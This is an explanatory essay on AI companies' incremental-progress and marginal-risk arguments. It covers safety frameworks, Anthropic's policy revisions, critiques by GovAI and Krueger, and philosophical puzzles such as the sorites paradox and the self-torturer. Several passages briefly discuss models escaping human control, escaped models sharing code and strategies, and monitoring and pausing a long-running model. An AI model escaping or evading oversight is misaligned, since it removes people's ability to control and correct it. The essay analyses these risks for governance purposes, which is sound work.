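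METR's other estimate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity, e^L, is another way to express the same thing. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

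OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict the company's own code. METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If the time between models stayed the same, the drop in loss from one model to the next would be about seven times as large as before.

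According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it to define shared limits on AI. But perplexity is calculated from a model's average loss over a large amount of text. If the loss falls by 1 on the hardest 1% of the text and stays the same elsewhere, the average loss falls by 0.01 and perplexity by about 1%, even if the hard text includes the reasoning that someone would need for an attack. Perplexity could fall further because the model got better at predicting how programmers format their code, which is harmless. The figures also come from one company, and they describe its models before the later training that shapes their behaviour.

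The faster fall in loss is a reason to give continuity arguments less weight than before, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that a dangerous threshold is near.

### The doomed rock climber

Even if developers do learn how to make each step safer, this might not be good news. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for some chalk. The chalk will help her get higher but won't keep her from falling, so giving it to her only means that she falls from a greater height. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

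1. A safety failure will occur (for example, an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths).
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

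An optimist would reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety also takes great precision, unlike causing damage. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

This reply is strongest if development never stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure does 1 unit of damage at the first level of AI ability and twice as much at each level after that, and that the first failure ends development. The chance of failure at each level is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them. If developers stop after five levels, the expected damage is 2.5 without the measures and about 2.2 with them. If they go on to a sixth level, it is 3 without the measures and about 4.1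 with them. Measures that cut the chance of failure to 1% reduce the expected damage if developers stop by the eighth level, but increase it if they go further.

Cappelen and colleagues have a good argument against relying on safety measures that only postpone a failure, but it is much weaker against safety measures combined with a willingness to stop. They mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

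Cappelen and colleagues consider another reply, which they call holism, that looks beyond the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI disasters are so fixed in advance. A small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

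Their answer depends on how people would react to a small disaster. The climber's fall from four feet ends her climb, but if AI companies carried on after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, withholding safety measures would have caused that disaster without preventing the later one.

Holists can also say that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. That doesn't follow if the lessons of one failure make later climbs less dangerous. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI did so with its long-running model, partly because it was monitoring the model. Monitoring differs in this way from a climber's chalk, which doesn't help anyone learn why climbers fall.

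The remaining reply is to limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, using the word more narrowly than the companies do. They don't object to ordinary examples, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system spreads, unless these encourage faster development. But they think that undoing damage is even harder than preventing it. They add that a measure which makes the timing of failures less predictable can raise the expected damage. If the damage a failure would do doubles every year, a certain failure in year five does 32 units of damage, while a failure equally likely in year three or year seven does 68 on average. The arithmetic is right, but stockpiling antiviral drugs has no obvious effect on when AI fails.

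Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so she might be better off with them even if she fell from higher up. OpenAI's ability to pause its long-running model and withdraw access seems more like a handle than chalk, provided the company can still do so with a much more capable model.

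## Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models

A company that could stop may still see no point in doing so if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker mitigations. Anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from the competitor's model, so the company's own model seems to add little risk. The company might then ask why it should spend time and money on mitigations that hardly make the world safer.

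Safety rules in other industries rarely depend on how much risk competitors pose. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. Their October 2025 brief, the first of a planned series, examines how AI companies use incremental-progress arguments and where those arguments can go wrong.

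### What the companies' policies allow

At that time, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they thought it was justified.

Companies word this comparison in very different ways. Amazon asks whether a model gives more help than public research or existing tools, which might include other companies' models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but may still accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

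The most detailed conditions are in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Another developer might build or release a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable mitigations. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, provided that it

- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
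- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its mitigations stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, and the new one drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Anthropic's policy at the time was looser than OpenAI's clause in some ways. Anthropic could lower its mitigations when a competitor was merely about to pass a capability threshold, and it didn't promise to stay safer than that competitor. But it did promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government to reduce it. OpenAI's clause includes no promise to lobby for regulation.

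OpenAI's clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company would revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework in September to classify its Astra model, which became the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Three difficult judgements

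To use the argument properly, a company has to show that the competitor's model has passed a capability threshold, that the competitor's mitigations are weaker, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks don't explain how companies would show any of this.

Judging a model's risk is hard even for the company that built it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a rival's model, and the rival's announcements may exaggerate what the model can do.

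Mitigations are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two developers may also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own mitigations work.

If a company had, say, an 80% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. Its errors may also be biased in its own favour, since a company under commercial pressure has a motive to overrate its own mitigations and underrate its rival's.

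### When the total risk would stay the same

The third judgement depends on the kind of harm. The argument is most plausible for deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon. Even then, it holds only if the terrorist knows about the competitor's weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Many would-be attackers may use the best-known model and never learn that a more helpful one exists. If 40 out of 100 attackers knew about the more helpful model and the rest relied on the best-known one, removing the best-known model's mitigations would help up to 60 more attackers. An attacker who knows about both might use one to plan and the other to write code.

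Accidents are different because the people harmed are not looking for a dangerous model. For example, some chatbots seem to worsen users' mental health, and a company's users don't become safer because a competitor treats its users carelessly. If two companies have 100 million users each and both have weak mitigations, about twice as many people are exposed as if only one did. A competitor's bad record is therefore no reason to expect that a company could lower its mitigations without increasing this kind of harm.

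Each additional dangerous model increases the risk of loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could exchange code and strategies, which might make them harder to contain than either would be alone.

The argument therefore works best when the threat is a well-informed attacker who can easily switch models. It works much less well for loss of control, the risk that many supporters of the escalation argument fear most. A company that cited one competitor's weakness to justify lowering all its mitigations would be relying on the argument even where it is least convincing.

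### Two ways for mitigations to erode

Even companies that judge all this correctly could weaken mitigations across the industry. This could happen quickly if every company measures itself against the least careful competitor, because once one company lowers its mitigations, the others may lower theirs to avoid losing business.

Ten companies might each block 99% of dangerous requests until one of them releases a new model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could then keep its promise to stay more protective than that developer by blocking 51%. If the other nine companies all followed the same rule, the share of dangerous requests that their models let through could rise from 1% to 49%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the third and hardest judgement.

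The other way is the gradual relaxation that Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company adds only a little risk. The public may be slower to object to this than to a sudden collapse, and unless a regulator or another body monitors the total risk, people may not notice how much it has grown.

Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who worked at five asbestos mines, none of which protected him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have become ill anyway from working at the other four. If the courts accepted this from all five, nobody would be responsible for his illness.

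Some legal systems avoid that result by dropping the usual test of whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. They hold each company liable even though its precautions alone would not have saved the worker. An AI company that had recognised a risk, installed mitigations and then weakened them because of a competitor would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

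### Krueger's objections

David Krueger thinks that appealing to marginal risk is mostly an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory that modifies viruses and has such poor security that it runs a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. If the staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless, he thinks, this obviously wouldn't make their own conduct acceptable. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he doesn't think it justifies putting everyone's lives at risk.

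Biologists do occasionally reason in the way he objects to. As Williams and colleagues point out, if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may regard the added risk from one more as fairly low. They are less likely to accept work on a new pathogen. By the same reasoning, an AI model that only matches existing ones is easier to justify than one that goes further. But laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

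Krueger also objects that a developer can evade the test by splitting the same progress into smaller steps. For a single developer, limiting how quickly it may raise the risk would solve this. Krueger hasn't seen anyone propose such a limit, although the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does something similar by capping how fast a firm may scale up a technology.

A separate limit for each company would not be enough, because the companies' increases compound. If one company raises the risk by 1% of its current level every month, the risk grows by about 13% in a year. If ten companies each do this, taking the others' latest models as their baseline, the risk more than triples in a year, even though each company could truthfully report adding only 1% each month.

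He objects to the general practice more than to any one company's decision. Companies that cite each other's recklessness could together produce a level of risk that each of them would reject. He wants them instead to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

### How little a third developer adds

Krueger at first suggested that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. Dividing a chance of human extinction by ten would hardly make it acceptable. One reply showed that a developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than he suggested.

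In the example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to decide the fate of the world. The first such system to arrive does decide it, because it prevents any later one from taking over. Whoever builds it, there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned and causes a catastrophe. With n developers, the chance that nobody builds such a system is 0.2ⁿ, so

chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

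| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer changes the outcome only if the other two both fail, which happens 4% of the time. It then has an 80% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, there is a 90% chance that its system is misaligned. The chance that the other two fail and the third builds a misaligned system is therefore 4% × 80% × 90%, or about 2.9%. In the other 96% of cases, another developer would have built an equally dangerous system.

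Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple. The estimate is nearly right when the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers had a 1% chance of building such a system, the third developer would add about a third of the total risk. The estimate fails when the catastrophe is so likely that adding or removing one developer makes little difference.

The corrected arithmetic makes the test look worse, though. All three developers are in the same position, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points. Their marginal risks add up to 8.6 points, while the total risk is 89.3%. If all three stopped, the risk would fall to zero, but comparing any one developer with the others shows only a small part of that benefit. The five mines are a more extreme case, because each one's marginal contribution to the worker's illness is zero.

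The example leaves out two things that Krueger mentions. AI companies use similar technology, so their systems may share the same flaw. If they do, one more company adds even less risk, because either all of the systems are dangerous or none are. But more companies mean more competition, which may make everyone less careful. If the third developer's arrival made all three hurry, so that 95% of their systems were misaligned rather than 90%, the total risk would be 94.2%, and the third developer would have added nearly 8 percentage points instead of 2.9.

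### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy used to treat a reckless competitor as an emergency, but now treats competition as a normal part of planning. The first version, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

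In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception. The company might now lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent mitigations and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. The May 2025 version kept this wording.

Both versions also began with a much firmer statement, and the exception for competitors was in a footnote. In 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

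Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It committed to maintaining its existing mitigations whatever competitors did. But it turned some stronger future measures, including security good enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

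Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong mitigations and could weaken them if competitors did less. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The two approaches might often lead to the same mitigations if companies had perfect information about each other's models, but they know little about them. When a company is unsure about its rivals, the old policy would have kept its mitigations strong, while the new one leaves the stronger measures optional. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply.

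The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and contains three of these commitments. Two apply only to AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match their overall reduction of risk and delay if necessary.

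Under the third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's mitigation that is much better than its own and no more expensive, though it won't necessarily delay while it does so. These promises reward good behaviour by competitors, but the second applies only if all of them behave well, so one reckless company with a sufficiently capable model would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider a pause in situations the commitments don't cover.

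Version 3.4 also restricts how Anthropic may use the argument that it adds little risk. If the company finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish more than its usual risk assessment. It must compare its models and mitigations with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

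When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, which is a real check on the chief executive. But both bodies are Anthropic's own, whereas in 2023 the company had promised to consult governments before it loosened its restrictions because of a competitor. The special rules also apply only if Anthropic concludes that the risk across the industry is high.

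### The argument for carrying on

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own can leave everyone worse off. The total risk depends on all the developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe than before.

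This is a stronger argument than "we add little", because it implies that the careful company's presence lowers the risk. Suppose that one of the three developers in the earlier example is better at alignment, so that its systems are misaligned only 50% of the time. If each developer is equally likely to be first, the chance of catastrophe is

0.992 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 76%.

If the careful developer withdraws, the chance rises to 86.4%. Staying in would lower the risk even if far more of the developer's systems were misaligned, as long as the share stayed below about 81%. A company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe could therefore have a good reason to build systems it considered extremely dangerous.

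Promising a pause in advance also has practical drawbacks. Some of the strongest security measures could take years to build, and less careful competitors could catch up in that time. A pause might also fail to warn governments. If they didn't already believe in the danger, they might conclude that the company was exaggerating, while its investors and staff left for rivals. A leading company may have more influence when it proposes that everyone stop, since nobody can suspect it of wanting to stop because it is behind.

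The argument depends on how the other companies respond. In the example, a developer whose systems are misaligned 80% of the time slightly lowers the total risk, from 86.4% to about 86%. If its presence makes the other two hurry, and 95% of their systems are misaligned as a result, the total rises to 89.3%. Speeding up the race can therefore outweigh a modest advantage in safety. Every company can also believe that it is safer than average, which can't be true of all of them.

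Krueger doubts that stopping together would be as hard as companies suggest. If a single project had a 72% chance of ending in catastrophe, a sensible company wouldn't want to run it even with no competitors. Each company would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Companies in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to make them stop, because each would gain by going ahead whatever the others did.

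However, this works only if the companies agree about the danger. A competitor that puts the risk at 1% may see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and promises to cooperate won't change its mind, though government enforcement might. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier.

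Some recent evidence suggests that one company can slow down alone. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen security, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the systems being monitored. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for competitors to do the same. But a two-week pause is weak evidence about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

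Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They also think that Anthropic was already unlikely to pause, and that the footnote about competitors had made its commitment conditional. But many people had understood the commitment as binding, Anthropic had not corrected them, and some of them now trust its promises less.

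They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also welcome the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

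They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A broken promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would probably have less effect than either. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

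Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's own reasoning implies the company should push harder for regulation, since only rules that bind everyone would solve the problem it describes. Dario Amodei has since joined public calls for a slowdown, which partly answers this criticism. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. That would help start a race to the bottom, which is the risk Anthropic was responding to.

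## Why no single step looks like the place to stop

A company that promises to pause has to decide when to do so. The escalation argument's third premise is that no step stands out as the right moment. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the fourth century BC.

### The sorites paradox

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. Adding one more grain can't make the difference, so two grains don't make a heap either, and neither do three. Repeating this step enough times leads to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes that philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides.

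The reasoning also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops it being a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Someone who argues that each AI model is acceptable because it barely differs from the last acceptable one can justify any level of danger. By the same reasoning, someone could start from a model that is plainly too dangerous, work back one small difference at a time, and conclude that a pocket calculator is too dangerous. Small differences between neighbouring models therefore don't show whether a much earlier or later model is acceptable.

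Philosophers most often respond by rejecting the claim that one grain never makes the difference, but they disagree about why it is false. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, which nobody can know. Many others think there is no fact about which grain makes the difference, because people have never used the word "heap" precisely enough to settle it.

Both possibilities come up with AI. There may be a first model that could escape from its developer's computers and survive outside, even if nobody can tell which it is. But "unacceptably risky" is more like "heap", since nothing special happens between a 1.9% risk and a 2% risk. In either case, some models can still clearly fit the description.

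### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn added a reason to take each step. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to go up. At the top he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

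He should clearly turn the dial a few times and stop before the pain gets bad. Explaining why he should stop at, say, 300 is much harder, because 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more.

Quinn answers that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it unless he learns something new. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 25 might stop at 26 instead. He would be richer and couldn't tell the pain from what he had planned for, so it's hard to see what he would have done wrong. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a self-torturer who never makes a plan can't break one, but has clearly made a mistake if he ends up at 1,000.

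Tenenbaum and Raffman compare avoiding a life of pain to writing a book. An author has to write on many days, but the book doesn't depend on any particular day. An author who never writes is therefore irrational, even if taking any single day off was not. In the same way, the self-torturer's whole series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice was. On this view, she doesn't need a plan. She may stop at any reasonable setting, even though the next one would look better on its own, but she must not go too far.

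White objects that this doesn't explain when someone may turn down an option that looks better. He imagines a person writing an article in an office while a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation. The article needs many writing sessions but not this one, so going home would protect the writer's health without harming the article. The writer should obviously leave. But a simple rule that explains why, such as "take the option that clearly helps one of your projects if it does no noticeable harm to the others", also implies that the self-torturer should take the money every week.

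White thinks the self-torturer's mistake is to judge each setting against the "shifting baseline" of the one before. In White's view, the self-torturer should turn the dial only if that could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, even if he never made one. To find the limit, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The self-torturer compares settings far enough apart for him to have clear preferences, such as 0, 50 and 100. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting on the list, but would rather have stopped at some earlier one than go to 350, he should stop at 300.

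An AI company could do something similar by comparing, for example, every fifth model with all the earlier stages, including the AI of 2023. This is stricter than a comparison with 2023 alone, because it would also rule out a model that was a better place to stop than the AI of 2023 but a worse one than the AI of two years earlier. White's rule applies only if people knew enough at the start to make a plan and nothing unforeseen has changed since. Nobody in 2023 knew enough about the models of 2026 to make such a plan, so a company would have to revise its plan as it learned more, and each revision would be a chance to move the stopping point.

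A more orthodox answer is that one of the turns isn't worth taking. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson gives a version in which each turn brings money worth 5 units, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so the self-torturer should stop at 10. By setting 16 she is worse off than if she had never started. Real people don't know their preferences this exactly, so they have a zone of best settings instead of a single one. Elson thinks she may stop anywhere in the zone but not beyond it. He admits that increases in pain that truly can't be felt remain a problem for every view, including his.

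### The harmless torturers

The self-torturer hurts only himself, but the people in a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which McMahan (2021) restates, hurt others. Each of a thousand people has a button that gives each of a thousand victims an imperceptible electric shock for eight hours. If they all press, the victims suffer terribly, but no victim would notice if one person refused. Parfit thought each person still acts wrongly, because each knowingly takes part in a set of acts that together do great harm.

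Kagan (2011) thinks the expected consequences of each act are enough to explain why it is wrong. He starts with cases where a small act might trigger a large effect. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) illustrates this with buying a chicken. If a shop orders chickens in batches of N, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in N chance of triggering an order for N more. The expected effect is 1/N × N, or one chicken.

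Kagan argues that the torturers are in the same position. The victims would report no pain before the first press and terrible pain after the last, so there must be some press at which their answer changes. Each torturer risks being the one who makes that press.

Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan had been too quick to rule out cases like the heap, in which no single press makes the victim feel worse. She has since argued that people can help bring about an outcome even if their own act makes no difference to whether it happens. If she is right, a torturer can have a reason to refuse even when there is no chance that his press will make the difference.

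Simple arithmetic supports Kagan. If a thousand presses do 1,000 units of harm, they average one unit each, so they can't all be harmless. Anyone who rejects this argument has to deny that the harm divides into exact amounts. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* similarly suggests that in some cases there may be no definite fact about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

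Nefsky also imagines that each torturer gets a clear benefit from pressing, which makes the case more like selling AI. In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), Chappell answers that if the benefit outweighs the added pain, repeating the trade a thousand times is worthwhile too, and if it doesn't, nobody should press even once.

This answer creates some difficulty for the escalation argument. If the benefits of every AI step outweighed the added risk, counting everyone's gains and losses, then the whole sequence would be worth it. Someone who thinks the sequence is a mistake should therefore expect at least one step to be a mistake too. The assessor may, for example, have ignored losses to other people, missed a risk too small for the tests to detect, or overlooked how taking one step makes the next more likely.

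### How AI steps differ

Kagan's reasoning applies more easily to AI than to the torturers, because the main harm from AI is a chance of disaster rather than a slight increase in pain, and a small chance can matter a great deal even if nobody notices it. Suppose a step adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. That step will almost certainly kill nobody, but it adds 80,000 expected deaths.

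Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a version of the puzzle that involves chance, in which a smoker gets the same pleasure from each cigarette and runs the same tiny risk that it will cause cancer. On the standard theory of rational choice, if the first cigarette is worth the risk, so is the ten-thousandth, so the smoker should either never smoke or never quit. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since someone who smokes a few and then quits seems rational. The all-or-nothing result is less of a problem for AI, where the steps aren't identical. If more capable systems are riskier, or if each improvement is less useful than the last, the standard theory can recommend stopping partway.

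AI steps are also fewer and larger than turns of Quinn's dial. If the yearly risk of catastrophe went from 0.1% to 5% over a thousand steps, each step would add about 0.005 percentage points on average, which no test could detect. Over twenty steps, the average would be about 0.25 points, so at least one step would have to add that much. Developers can sometimes tell when a step is large, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If no AI step stands out as especially risky, that may be because the tests are poor rather than because the steps are nearly identical.

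The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, so it is in his interest to stop at the right point. An AI company gets the revenue from a new model, but most of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision. Suppose a step is worth 2 units to the company and 3 to its customers, and causes 8 units of expected harm, of which the company bears 0.1 units. The company gains 1.9 units by going ahead, although the world loses 3.

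Quinn also lets the man try other settings at the start of each week and then return to his current one, so he can find out what 800 feels like while he is still at 50. AI developers can test a model before they release it, but they can't experience a catastrophe and then undo it, so they have to decide where to stop without that experience.

### Slippery slopes

People often object to a first step because they fear the last one. This is a fallacy if their only reason for linking the two is that each step between them is small. For example, models that write marketing emails are very different from models that design viruses, even if nobody can draw an exact line between them, so a government that allows the first can still have a principled reason to forbid the second.

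The argument can be a good one if taking the first step makes the later steps more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examines how a decision that someone supports might lead other people to make a later decision that the same person opposes. He describes several ways this can happen:

- **Lower costs.** A city that has installed street cameras can add face recognition cheaply. AI companies can likewise train their next model in the data centres they built for the last one.
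- **Changed attitudes.** People tend to assume that whatever the law allows is acceptable, so a release that nobody stopped can make the next one seem normal.
- **Inattention to small changes.** Opponents may not think a small change is worth a fight, and then face the same choice again later.
- **Political power.** A decision can strengthen the people who want the next one, as when an AI company spends its new revenue on lobbying.

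Krueger's claim that the train's brakes are wearing out is a slippery-slope argument of this better kind. Its strength depends on how much the first step raises the chance of the later one. Suppose a model would do 2 units of good, and a later model that would do 10 units of harm has a 20% chance of being built. If releasing the first model raises that chance to 50%, expected harm rises by 3 units, which outweighs the good. If the chance rises only to 30%, expected harm rises by 1 unit, and the release is still worthwhile. A release can even make the next step less likely, if it goes wrong in public and people become more careful.

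The philosopher Michael Bratman defends Quinn's advice with a slippery-slope argument. If the self-torturer abandons her plan to stop at 25, he argues, she should expect to go all the way to 1,000, because she has little reason to think she would keep to any later plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can stop at 26.

That seems right about one person with good self-control. It is less convincing about a company, where managers change, investors want growth and people can cite every past exception as a reason for the next. A line can therefore be worth keeping even if its exact place is arbitrary. People don't become fit to vote overnight at eighteen, but a fixed age saves officials from having to judge each voter's maturity and prevents a government from letting in only the teenagers who support it.

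### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, recommends that developers draw such lines in advance. Under such a commitment, if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer must have certain mitigations in place or delay until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get this help from it.

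People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who think it is far off give up little by agreeing. The company also decides before it has a finished model to sell. This is much like Quinn's advice to choose a stopping point before the first turn of the dial.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety policies and finds that nine include capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

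California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they define their thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a new model reaches the highest level, the developer can satisfy this particular requirement by adding a higher one.

### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

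Anthropic built its first policy, in 2023, around if-then commitments. It defined the mitigations for the next levels of ability in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event, in which it would add mitigations and then use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. It added the stronger mitigations anyway, to be safe, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

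Biology was Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

This zone resembles the one in which Elson lets the self-torturer stop, except that better experiments could resolve some of the uncertainty. They could measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but no experiment could establish exactly how much help is too much. Anthropic's decision to add mitigations while still unsure was a sensible response to both kinds of uncertainty. A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed the line will act too late if each proof takes longer than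 the next step.

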